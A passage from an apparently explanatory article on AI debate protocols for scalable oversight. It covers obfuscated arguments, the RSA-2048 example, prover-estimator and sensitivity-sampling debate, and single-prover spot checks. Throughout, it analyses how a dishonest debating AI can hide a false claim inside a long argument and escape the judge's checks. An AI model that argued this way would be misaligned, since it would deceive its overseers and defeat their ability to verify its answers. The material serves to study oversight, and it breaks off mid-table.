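Alice can now split each claim again. To support any claim $X$, she picks a new statement $B$ and asserts "if $B$, then $X$" and "if ($B$ implies $X$), then $X$". When $X$ is true, both of these are true. When $X$ is false, exactly one of them is, and which one depends on $B$. If she starts from a false claim, ten rounds of splitting give her 1,024 claims, one of which is false. If Bob guesses at every split, he leads the judge to a true claim in 1,023 debates out of 1,024.

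No judge would take claims about the digits of π seriously in an argument about a bridge, so the human debaters chose sub-claims that sounded like part of an honest argument. A good sub-claim is relevant to the question, almost certainly true if Alice's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After many such sub-claims, she has either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to support any conclusion she likes.

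Judges can't recognize these arguments by their length either, because honest arguments can also be long and fail if a single claim is wrong. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments about their physics questions, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. An honest argument may also differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, because an expert's shortcuts have to be spelled out for a layperson.

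The honest arguments were also difficult for the judge. Where they ended in claims simple enough to judge, the debaters' probabilities for a claim differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect.

### A factor that nobody can find

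Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as a simplified illustration. A security company published this 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, as a factoring challenge. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors except 1 and itself.

Both debaters know that she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. If $n$ is an odd prime, then $2^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. For $n = 91$ the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test is a stricter version that uses randomly chosen numbers in place of 2. If an odd number isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices would each prove that it isn't. For RSA-2048, testing each choice takes a few thousand multiplications.

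Alice nevertheless argues that RSA-2048 is prime. If a number isn't prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under $2^{1024}$. She claims that neither the lower half nor the upper half of that range contains a factor. Bob picks a half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number divides RSA-2048. Alice can place each split so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side. If Bob reliably knew which side to attack, he could factor RSA-2048, and no known method does that in a reasonable time.

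A judge who can test more numbers directly shortens the debate. Barnes and Christiano don't calculate by how much, but the amount follows from the halving.

| Judge | Halvings that Bob must guess | Bob's chance of reaching the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one number | about 1,024 | 1 in $10^{308}$ |
| Tests a billion numbers | about 994 | 1 in $10^{299}$ |
| Tests $2^{80}$ numbers (about $10^{24}$) | about 944 | 1 in $10^{284}$ |
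| Accepts the Miller-Rabin argument | none | not needed |

A billion is about $2^{30}$, so a judge who can check intervals a billion times longer removes about 30 halvings out of 1,024. Bob's chance becomes a billion times better but is still practically zero. The judge who accepts the Miller-Rabin argument settles the question at once, with a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion divisions.

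The judges in the first three rows differ in how large a piece of Alice's argument they can check. The judge in the last row checks none of it but knows a different argument for the opposite conclusion. Being able to check a larger piece helps against obfuscation only when that piece is a substantial part of the argument, whereas knowing another argument can help however long Alice's is.

The example also shows that smaller steps can be harder to check, although claims about smaller intervals are normally easier. The claim about the whole range is easy to check because it is just the claim that the number is prime, but the claims about its two halves are hard. Alice obfuscates by splitting the easy question into these hard ones. A judge who could settle the claim about any interval could find the factor with about 1,024 questions.

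### Could Bob simply offer the other argument?

Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, both debaters put forward arguments, so Bob can present the Miller-Rabin test and a proof that it works. But when Bob says he knows Alice's argument contains an error that he can't find, she can say the same about his proof. If the judge checks a few claims from each argument, they will almost certainly all be true, because only a tiny fraction of Alice's claims are false and none of Bob's are.

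Barnes and Christiano don't believe that the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate. Bob's proof is short enough for the judge to check completely, and Bob can point out that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The judge can therefore take Alice's failure to find an error as good evidence that there is none, without taking Bob's failure to find a factor as evidence that the number is prime. Barnes and Christiano worry about questions where the honest argument is also long and the judge can't tell how hard its errors would be to find.

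A reader suggested that Bob start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that Bob's reasons for thinking so may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach gets messy and another stays clean, without having an argument for it. Barnes told Filan that in a mechanics debate she might find it suspicious if someone avoided an energy argument, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like.

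Experience in a field can also make a judge stronger, in a way that has little to do with checking bigger steps. A judge with a physicist's experience can recognise an odd line of argument without Bob explaining it, and can tell when a missing rebuttal is significant. Such experience is least available on the questions where people most need debate, where the AI systems know more than any judge.

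### Why the PSPACE theorem still holds

The theorem of Irving and colleagues is about optimal play, so obfuscated arguments don't contradict it. An optimal Bob can divide RSA-2048 by every number up to its square root, find the smaller prime, and pick the right interval every time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the problem as a failure of earlier protocols when the debaters have equal but limited computing power.

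Several researchers had raised this possibility years before the experiments. The new finding in 2020 was that it came up in ordinary debates about physics, without any cryptography. Barnes and Christiano had never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that a system could use shortcuts to solve some problems that would take exponentially many steps to explain to a person, and that debate would let it explain only the disputed part. They now consider that hope too optimistic, because a shortcut to the answer doesn't necessarily help a debater find an error in an opponent's long argument.

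They estimate that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time calculations, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA is like NP, the class that Hubinger gave for debate without optimal play, except that the judge may flip coins while checking the proof and accept a small chance of error. Even this assumes rules that let the judge check the proof. In the halving debate about RSA-2048, the judge can reach the wrong verdict on a question in P that it could have answered alone, because the rules only let it test the last number.

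### Repairs before 2025

None of the rules the team had already added solves the problem. When Bob gives up some reward to choose the next point of dispute, he recovers it only if he reaches the error, which he almost never does here.

Barnes and Christiano also tried a better way of scoring probabilities. Suppose Alice says that a claim is 99.99% likely to be true, when the honest figure is 98%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, Alice wins 98% of the time. They therefore used a scoring rule that penalises her heavily when the claim turns out false. But this penalty applies only in a debate that reaches the false claim. If Bob guesses among 1,024 claims, that happens in one debate in 1,024, and with RSA-2048 it never happens.

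Another rule lets Bob take Alice's earlier claims as given. He can then say that there is an even chance that the lower half contains no factor, and that if it contains none, the upper half must contain one. This is exactly what he knows, but he still can't tell which half to pursue. If he keeps pursuing the claims that must be false on Alice's assumptions, he eventually has to say that the last remaining number is a factor, given that no other number is. The judge divides, finds that it isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

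Barnes hoped that imitative generalisation would help with knowledge that comes from patterns in data rather than step-by-step reasoning. If a debater says that a rule of thumb worked on its training data, an opponent would have to remember every example to challenge it. In imitative generalisation, people judge the rule itself once. Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands in snow, so a neural network might learn that snow means husky. Imitative generalisation instead searches for a written guide that people find plausible in advance and that enables them to label the photographs correctly. People would reject the snow rule and prefer one about grey fur and pointed ears. They then use the guide to label new photographs, and the network learns from their labels.

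Barnes told Filan that she had no version in mind that seemed likely to work in practice. Nobody can search through every possible guide, and the hardest part is finding a form of guide that people can understand and that is as easy to optimise as a neural network.

In 2024, researchers working on doubly-efficient debate explored a way for Bob to test whether Alice can do what she claims. He multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy wrongly claims that an interval contains no factor, Bob can prove the error because he knows the factors. But the copy can answer "I don't know", and the judge would need a reason to think that Bob's number and the one in the debate are equally hard to factor before counting this against Alice. Bob must also choose his number so that Alice can't tell it from a real question. For some problems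 based on cryptographic hash functions, he can't feasibly produce even one example with a known solution. The researchers did not find general conditions under which the test works.

Checking enough of the argument did work. If the argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in full, a model trained to imitate a human judge can look for errors in every step. Otherwise, Barnes and Christiano concluded, people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That is true of small arguments and of robust ones, which fail only when many of their claims are false. Suppose that an argument has 1,000 claims and the judge checks 30 of them at random. If a single false claim ruins the argument, the judge has a 3% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 claims are false, the judge has a 96% chance of finding one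 of them.

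## Stable arguments: protocols of 2025 and 2026 in which the judge's step size sets the cost

Theorems about two protocols formalize the difference between robust and fragile arguments for debaters with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the first, prover-estimator debate, in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026. In it, Bob only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than name the false one. In the second, from October 2026, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure.

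Both protocols use a number $\rho$ to measure how fragile an argument is. The work needed to oversee the debate grows with a power of $\rho$, and the exponent depends on $d$, the number of times the debaters must split a claim before the judge can settle it. A judge with a larger step size can settle claims sooner, which lowers $d$.

### Alice picks and Bob estimates

In the halving debate, Bob picks the half he disputes. In prover-estimator debate, Alice picks.

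1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely a yes is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims. A rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote, turns answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. Together with the rule, these imply a new probability for the claim.
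4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same measure.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they return to step 2 with it. After $d$ levels the judge settles the claim that is left, and the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Alice can also earn a small reward at the start, and her chance of getting it rises with the probability Bob assigns to her answer.

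Suppose a software change works, Alice says so, and Bob puts the probability at 20%. Alice says this is too low. If Bob's probabilities for her sub-claims then imply 90%, she gains in proportion to the 70-point difference. If they still imply 20%, at least one of them must be wrong, and Alice picks the worst one for the next level. Bob can keep his probabilities too low until the last level, where the judge's answer replaces his. The stakes rise at every level, so Alice's gain when Bob finally concedes outweighs any earlier losses. In the 2025 version, the stakes rise by a factor of 80 per level if the protocol tolerates an error of $\epsilon = 0.1$ in a probability.

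### Winning without finding the error

When Alice is dishonest in the bridge argument, either her claim about a digit of π or her claim about what follows from it is false. Under the old rules, Bob had to guess which.

Now he can say that one of the two claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies a probability of zero that the bridge is safe, which matches his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then picks a claim, say the one about the digit, and has to say whether 50% is too high or too low. She has no idea, so on average she gains nothing there either.

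After ten rounds of splitting, Bob gives each of the 1,024 claims a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. The judge will still almost certainly find the last claim true, but this verdict now gains Alice almost nothing because Bob predicted it.

Real arguments are rarely this tidy. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a software change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its programmer is unlikely to know where they are. A reviewer can still say that each part has a fair chance of being wrong, and the programmer can't reliably show that any of these estimates is unreasonable. To win, an honest programmer has to supply enough tests that the change looks sound even to a reviewer who doubts each individual test.

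The proof mainly has to show that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions, even if the probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct them by online gradient descent, which adjusts a set of numbers step by step to reduce an error. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice could use her own abilities to tell his probabilities from the true answers, the method shifts them to remove that advantage. After a limited number of corrections she has no reliable objection left, and Bob only needs to be large enough to apply those corrections.

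In the 2025 version, Bob's size is at most of the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{2q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

steps, each of which may consult a copy of Alice. Here $n$ is the length of the question and $\eta$ is the advantage that Bob still lets Alice have. The factor $2^{2q}$ is about a million for ten sub-claims and about $4 \times 10^{59}$ for 99, so the bound is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

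The construction also can't be run in practice, because every correction compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. The theorem therefore shows that a modest Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. Irving explained in the comments on the post that if Alice is a different or stronger model, she may be able to navigate arguments that Bob can't defend against. Two copies of the same model come closer to meeting this condition.

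### How thinly Bob can spread an error

The protocol is weakest when an honest Alice faces a dishonest Bob. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and exactly 50 do. Bob says that one of the 50 is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives the claim a probability of zero, which is completely wrong, but he is only two percentage points off on any single paper. If each paper rests on its own evidence in the same way, he can reduce the error to 0.04 points at the next level. After a few levels, his errors are too small to be worth pointing out.

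If 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, Bob can't do this. At least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so he has to understate some paper's probability by at least $17/66$, or about 26 percentage points.

Stability puts a number on this difference. Let $M$ be the rule that combines the answers, $z$ the correct answers to the sub-claims, and $z'$ any random set of answers, such as one drawn from Bob's probabilities. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every such $z'$,

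$$P[M(z') \neq M(z)] \;\le\; \rho \cdot \max_i P[z'_i \neq z_i].$$

The right-hand side contains the largest error on any single sub-claim, and the left-hand side is the resulting error on the claim. For the 50 papers $\rho$ is 50, and for the 66 it is about 4. If an argument needs all $q$ sub-claims to be true, then $\rho = q$.

The first version of the paper measured Bob's errors on conditional probabilities, the probability he gives each answer once the answers to the earlier sub-claims are known. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that this was a mistake, and the definition above, from the July 2026 revision, uses marginal probabilities, the probability of each answer by itself.

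An example that is not in the paper shows why it matters. Suppose all 99 papers support the claim, and Bob says there is a 10% chance that all of them are wrong and a 90% chance that none is. Each paper's own probability is only 10 points too low, and so is the probability of the claim. But the conditional probabilities are far off, because if the first paper turns out to be wrong, Bob is certain that the second is wrong too. The first definition required every conditional probability to be nearly right, so it left out cases like this one and tested arguments only against errors that are almost independent across papers. A majority of 99 easily survives those errors, but Bob can also make correlated ones.

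The correction makes the condition harder to meet. The 2025 theorem assumed $\rho = \tfrac12$, so errors shrink on the way up the argument. With marginal probabilities, $\rho$ can never be below 1, because Bob can always be wrong about everything at once.

The marginal definition also weakens one of the paper's suggestions for making fragile arguments stable. The 2025 version proposed replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, a technique von Neumann used in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Suppose an argument has 20 steps that all have to be right, and each step has a majority vote behind it. Under the first definition, enough votes make the argument stable. Under the marginal definition, $\rho$ lies between 20 and 40 however many votes there are, because Bob can concentrate all his doubts on a majority of the votes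 for one step. The paper doesn't state this bound, but it follows from the definition. The voting method also relied from the start on independent evidence, which nothing in the protocol checks. Somebody has to know that the ten studies behind a claim did not all use the same faulty data set. If they did, the vote can make a false conclusion look well supported.

### The payoffs

Theorem 6.1 compares what Alice can earn by being right with what she can earn otherwise. In the 2025 version it reads as follows, for arguments with up to $n^c$ claims at the bottom:

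- Completeness: if the argument is stable and Alice can answer every sub-claim in it correctly, honest Alice's expected payoff is at least $(1-\epsilon)/n$, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, of the size given above, against whom her average payoff is at most $p/n + \eta$, where $p$ is the share of questions she answers correctly.

If $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are small, an Alice who is always right earns about $1/n$ and one who is right on 90% of questions earns at most about $0.9/n$, so she does best by being right. A second theorem states that when training settles, Alice answers more than a $1 - 4\epsilon$ fraction of the questions correctly. If her average payoff stays clearly below $1/n$, developers could infer that either she is still giving wrong answers or she has no stable argument for the right ones.

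The gap between the payoffs for honest and dishonest play is small, but it would be smaller without the stability condition. If Bob picked sub-claims blindly in an ordinary recursive debate, the gap would be $1/n^c$. For a question of 1,000 bits and an argument with a million claims, developers would need about a million debates to see Bob catch an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol would need on the order of $n$ debates, or about a thousand. If errors can grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, as the corrected definition allows, $\eta$ has to be of the order of $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ to keep the two payoffs separated.

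Soundness doesn't require stability, because Bob can hold Alice's payoff down even when she uses a fragile argument for a false claim. But fragile arguments make the protocol less useful, because an honest Alice can't earn her reward with one either. For example, an honest Alice might defend the claim that a 617-digit number is prime by splitting the possible factors into intervals. She is right, but her argument has the same form as the obfuscated one about RSA-2048, and the rules treat it the same way.

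Barnes did not think this should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she praised the technical work but doubted that the protocol handles the examples from 2020. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote UK AISI's safety case sketch, thought that most people who knew about the problem had not seen it that way, and that the result was significant for them.

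The disagreement seems to be more about prior expectations than about the theorem. Soundness when Bob's ability is similar to Alice's is a real advance over rules that an obfuscating Alice could beat every time. Whether the protocol is useful depends on how many questions have stable arguments, and the theorem gives no evidence about how many do.

### Picking a sub-claim in proportion

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen proposed simpler rules for the same class of arguments. In their example, an AI system has written a social science paper in which it claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of correct papers in the field support it. Alice says two thirds do.

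Bob randomly picks one of the papers Alice counted as support, so he doesn't need to read the whole literature. If her conclusion is false, she must have wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers as support. One sixth is a quarter of two thirds, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper she lied about.

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, being wrong about just one of them would overturn her conclusion, and checking one of the 50 at random would find that error only one time in 50. Bob may then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

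The full protocol repeats this at every level:

1. Alice splits the claim and says which sub-claims are true. By the agreed rule, her answers must support the claim she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If $\rho$ is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with it.
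4. After $d$ levels, the judge settles the claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Bob uses fractional block sensitivity, a measure from query complexity theory, both to quantify how sensitive the conclusion is to errors and to choose a sub-claim. He gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ such that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest sum, $\rho$, and then picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$.

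With 66 supporting papers out of 99, every set of 17 supporting papers must have a total weight of at least 1. Each supporting paper therefore gets a weight of $1/17$, and $\rho = 66/17$, or about 3.9. The figure of 4 is for a large number of papers. With 50 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1, and $\rho = 50$.

The reason that Bob catches lies this way is short. If Alice's claim is false, the correct answers to the sub-claims would lead to the opposite conclusion. The sub-claims she got wrong are then a set of errors that overturns the conclusion, so their weight is at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The debate continues with another false claim, and the same holds at the next level. After $d$ levels,

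$$P[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, without knowing whether any of them is true. The PSPACE theorem requires much more of him.

The value of $\rho$ also depends on which answer Alice gives. If she says that a program has a bug, one failing input is enough, and $\rho$ is 1 because Bob can put all the weight on that input. If she says that none of 99 functions has a bug, all 99 sub-claims have to be true, and $\rho$ is 99. "For all" claims therefore take more work in this protocol than "there exists" claims.

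With $\rho = 4$ and ten levels, the chance of catching a lie in a single debate is about one in a million, so a dishonest Alice might win nearly every debate. Repeating the debate around $\rho^d \log n$ times makes it almost certain that she loses at least once, while an honest Alice with a stable argument never loses.

### Every question or the average question

The two protocols cover the same class of stable arguments but give different guarantees.

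| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob has to work out | probabilities that Alice can't improve on | how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims |
| Where the guarantee holds | on average over the questions | on every single question |
| Kind of equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | dominant strategies |

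An average guarantee is enough to reward honesty in training, but it lets Alice get away with lies on a small share of questions, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones. The first protocol relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. Bob's probabilities are built to suit one particular Alice, so he may need different ones if her strategy changes. The second protocol uses dominant strategies, which are best whatever the opponent does. Bob's weights depend only on the answers in front of him, and an honest Alice wins against any Bob. The paper introducing the second protocol predicts that training towards dominant strategies will be much more stable and tractable in practice, but it reports no training experiments.

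With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 10$, the sampling protocol needs on the order of $4^{10}$, or about a million, debates, while the $1/\eta^2$ term in the size of the estimator is on the order of $4^{22}$, or about 18 trillion, before the other factors. Both figures are upper bounds, and a better proof might lower the second.

### No cheaper protocol with a black-box judge

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also contains a proof that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every split in Alice's argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and each claim at the bottom needs a separate judgement. Bob is honest and works together with the judge, and the two can see the whole argument. If they want to reach the right verdict with an error probability of at most $e$, they have to put at least

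$$m \ge (1-2e)\,\rho^d$$

questions to the judgement oracle. For $\rho = 4$, $d = 10$ and an error of 10%, that is about 839,000 questions. The sampling protocol needs about 2.4 million debates to reduce its error to 10%, which is within a factor of three.

The proof starts from a world in which Alice's claim is true. Bob and the judge can't ask about every judgement, so some sets of judgements get little of their attention. Because the argument is sensitive, some change to the replies in at least one of these sets would overturn the conclusion. A second world differs only in those replies. Bob and the judge can tell the two worlds apart only if they ask about that set, and with $m$ questions the chance of this is at most $m/\rho^d$.

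This depends on treating human judgement as a black box, where the reply to one question implies nothing about the reply to another. Real judgements are related, so an engineer who knows why one call to a library is safe may know at once that 50 similar calls are safe too. The paper suggests getting past the limit by relaxing the black-box assumption or by letting Bob use the limits on Alice's computing power. In her comments, Barnes hoped for a protocol that accepts large, fragile arguments when the debaters have a faster way to know which part is false, as mathematicians sometimes do when they see at a glance that a proposed lemma can't be right.

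### What larger steps are worth

None of these papers compares judges of different strength, but their bounds make a calculation possible. The inference is as follows.

1. With the weaker judge, the debaters split the claim $d$ times, and exposing a lie takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates.
2. A stronger judge can settle claims $k$ levels higher up. The argument stays the same, but the debate stops $k$ levels earlier.
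3. The number of debates falls to the order of $\rho^{d-k}$, so the stronger judge divides it by $\rho^k$.

With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 10$, the weaker judge needs about 1,050,000 debates. A judge who can settle claims three levels higher needs $4^7$, or about 16,400, which is 64 times fewer. The lower bound falls by the same factor, so the weaker judge can't make up the difference with a better protocol, at least when judgement is a black box.

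In prover-estimator debate, the same three levels are worth more. The estimator's size grows with $1/\eta^2$, and $\eta$ is of order $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, so removing three levels divides the size by $4^{2 \times 3} = 4{,}096$. The factor $d^2$ also falls from 100 to 49, which roughly halves the size again.

In the 2018 model, a judge a thousand times faster shortened a debate from 100 exchanges to 90. Bob knew where the error was, so extra levels required only a few more messages from him. In the 2025 and 2026 protocols he has to search for the error, and each level multiplies the work of searching.

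How much a judge must improve to settle claims three levels higher depends on $q$. If each claim depends on 99 others, a claim three levels up depends on about 970,000 judgements at the bottom. To settle that claim directly, the judge has to give the answer that all of those judgements would have led to.

| How each claim rests on its sub-claims | $\rho$ | Bottom claims under one claim three levels up | Debates divided by |
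|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, two thirds true | 4 | 970,299 | 64 |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | 50 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| Both of two halves must be true | 2 | 8 | 8 |

A larger step size is therefore worth most where arguments are fragile, but fragile arguments may still need too many debates to be practical even with the better judge. In the second row, ten levels need about $10^{17}$ debates and seven levels still need almost $10^{12}$. In the third row, the saving equals the increase in step size. This matches the RSA-2048 example, where a judge who could test a billion numbers made Bob's chance a billion times better. In the first row, the debaters already do most of the computation, and a judge whose steps are nearly a million times larger reduces the number of debates only by a factor of 64.

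Improving the argument can reduce the number of debates more than improving the judge. If Alice could lower $\rho$ from 4 to 2 at every level, for example by finding more support for each claim, ten levels would need about 1,000 debates instead of a million. With $\rho = 4$, the judge would have to settle claims five levels higher to get the same saving. A judge who knows the field may also help lower $\rho$ by accepting a different and sturdier kind of evidence.

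### A million questions or one

The lower bound of $\rho^d$ is compatible with the earlier results in which a judge reads about $\log n$ bits or asks a person a single question, because it includes every question to the oracle, whether Bob or the judge asks it. In debate query complexity, Bob already knows where the error is, and in doubly-efficient debate, his predictions of human judgement don't count as questions to a person.

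If the debaters write out the whole argument, doubly-efficient debate needs only one real human judgement here as well. But with 99 sub-claims per claim and ten levels, the argument has about $10^{20}$ claims at the bottom, too many to write out. Sampling reduces the search to about a million paths.

Bob could do this search himself by running the million debates against copies of Alice and predicting what a person would say about the last claim in each. He would then lead the real debate to a claim he expects the judge to reject. Recording his ten choices, each among 99 sub-claims, takes about 66 bits, and a person settles one claim. This combination is an inference from the two sets of results. It works only if Bob predicts people well and Alice answers in the real debate as her copies did in the search.

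In that case the stronger judge saves machine time. If Bob can't predict the judge, a person has to settle the last claim in every debate, so the stronger judge saves human work. At one minute per claim, a million debates take almost nine years of full-time work and 16,400 take about seven weeks, provided the larger claims don't take longer to judge.

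## One prover instead of two: what the judge must do when the opponent is removed

In the debate protocols so far, a dispute between Alice and Bob determines which claim the judge checks. Without Bob, the judge has to choose the claim alone, and the extra work this takes is one measure of how much Bob helps.

If the judge knows every step of the computation, Bob adds little. Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge with random coins can settle every problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, even one who lies and can compute anything. This theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. A single prover therefore lets the judge solve the same problems as two optimal debaters do in the 2018 model, but the judge has to work differently.

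### Catching a lie with a random number

Suppose Alice claims that the formula "$x$ or $y$" is true for all four settings of $x$ and $y$. It is false when both are 0. The judge could try all four settings, but a formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$. So the judge uses the expression $x + y - xy$, which equals 1 when "$x$ or $y$" is true and 0 when it is false, but can also be evaluated at other numbers. Alice and the judge do all their arithmetic modulo 101.

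1. Alice adds up the expression for $y=0$ and $y=1$ and states the result as a formula in $x$. The true formula is $x+1$, which gives 1 for $x=0$ and 2 for $x=1$, a total of 3. She needs a total of 4, so she states $2x+1$.
2. The judge picks a random number for $x$, say 5. Alice's formula gives 11, while the true one gives 6.
3. Alice now has to defend the 11. With $x=5$ the expression is $5-4y$, and its values for $y=0$ and $y=1$ add up to 6. She needs 11, so she states $5+y$.
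4. The judge picks a random number for $y$, say 7. Alice's formula gives 12. The judge calculates $5+7-35=-23$, which is 78 after adding 101, and rejects her claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers the judge might pick. The probability that Alice avoids being caught over both rounds is at most 2%, and a larger prime makes that probability negligible. The proof for all of PSPACE handles "exists" and "for all" in a similar way.

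In step 4, the judge needs the value of the expression at $x=5$, $y=7$, which is not a setting of the formula. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ instead number the four clauses of a contract, and a person judges whether each clause is acceptable. The person can judge clause $(0,1)$, but there is no clause $(5,7)$. The value there is still defined as a weighted sum of the replies on the four real clauses, with weights 24, −28, −30 and 35, but the judge needs all four replies to calculate it. For a million clauses it would need a million replies, so the method saves no human work.

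### No shortcut for fragile computations

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no other method can fill this gap in general. For any running time $t$, there are computations of about $t$ steps with a random oracle that a judge facing one prover can't verify if the number of questions it asks is a vanishing fraction of $t$. This holds even with many rounds of questioning, and even if the protocol only has to withstand dishonest provers with limited computing power, so cryptography doesn't help.

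Chen and colleagues explain the result by the instability of such computations, whose output depends on every reply being correct. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are. In one case, every clause is fine. In the other, one randomly chosen clause is bad, and Alice behaves exactly as she would if it were fine. The judge can't tell the cases apart until it asks about the bad clause, and the chance that it does so within $m$ questions is at most $m/1{,}000$. The judge therefore has to ask at least 333 questions to be wrong at most a third of the time in each case, and at least 980 to be wrong at most 1% of the time.

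A second theorem by Barbara and colleagues covers tasks in which Alice must first find something, such as a set of clauses that work together. In these tasks, her messages must be about as long as what she found, even if the judge is allowed to ask many more questions than a full check would take.

In doubly-efficient debate, one human judgement is enough, so for this contract an honest Bob saves the judge between 332 and 979 of them.

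### Spot checks on a robust computation

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the kind of computation. They model the plan as a circuit in which $\ell$ gates query the oracle. The plan is *ε-robust* if changing up to $\varepsilon\ell$ of the replies never changes the result. If a changed reply leads to different queries later, only the change itself counts toward this limit, not its later effects.

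For example, suppose a bank has received a million complaints, and a regulator wants to know whether it handled most of them fairly. A person can judge one complaint at a time. If the true share is more than one percentage point from one half, changing 1% of the judgements doesn't change the answer, so Alice must misreport more than 10,000 complaints to give the wrong answer. The judge picks complaints at random for a person to check, and each check has at least a 1% chance of exposing her.

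After $k$ random checks, Alice escapes with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. One of the protocols uses $2/\varepsilon$ checks, or 200 here, so she escapes at most about 13% of the time. Reducing this to one in a thousand takes 688 checks. The same numbers of checks would be enough for a billion complaints. At one minute each, 200 checks take a little over three hours, while judging all the complaints here would take more than eight years of full-time work.

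Chen and colleagues require the plan to be robust on every input. A majority vote doesn't meet this condition, because some votes are close. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, require it only for the input at hand, so a majority vote qualifies whenever that vote isn't close. But the judge may not know whether the vote is close. If the bank handled 49.9% of the complaints fairly, Alice only has to misreport about 1,000 of them to claim a majority, and 200 checks miss all of these 82% of the time. The judge can guard against this by accepting her claim only if she reports that at least 51% were handled fairly.

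### Holding Alice to her replies

Random checks work only if Alice has committed to all her replies before she learns which ones the judge will check. Otherwise she can answer the checked ones truthfully and lie about the rest. The judge must also verify, without reading all her replies, that her conclusion follows from them.

Chen and colleagues give two ways of doing this. The first uses algebraic proofs, like the one about "$x$ or $y$", for the mechanical parts of the plan, where the judge does know the formula. If later questions depend on earlier replies, Alice also sends checksums at the start, chosen so that no two lists of replies close to the true one have the same checksum. In the second, Alice uses cryptography to condense her list of replies into a short fingerprint, and the judge then asks her to reveal entries at random positions. She can swap an entry only if she can find two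 lists with the same fingerprint, which is infeasible for a prover with limited computing power.

Guan and colleagues rewind Alice instead. They save her state once she has worked out her replies and restore it each time the judge wants to see an entry, so, like the copies in cross-examination, she can't adapt one reply to another.

The table shows the bounds for a plan with a million human judgements, a circuit 20 gates deep, a question of 1,000 bits and $\varepsilon = 1\%$. It omits constants and logarithmic factors. $D$ is the circuit's depth, $n$ is the length of the question, and $d$ is the number of layers of questions that depend on one another.

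| Protocol | Works against | Human judgements | Judge's computing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic, independent questions | any liar | $1/\varepsilon = 100$ | $\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n \approx 200{,}000$ |
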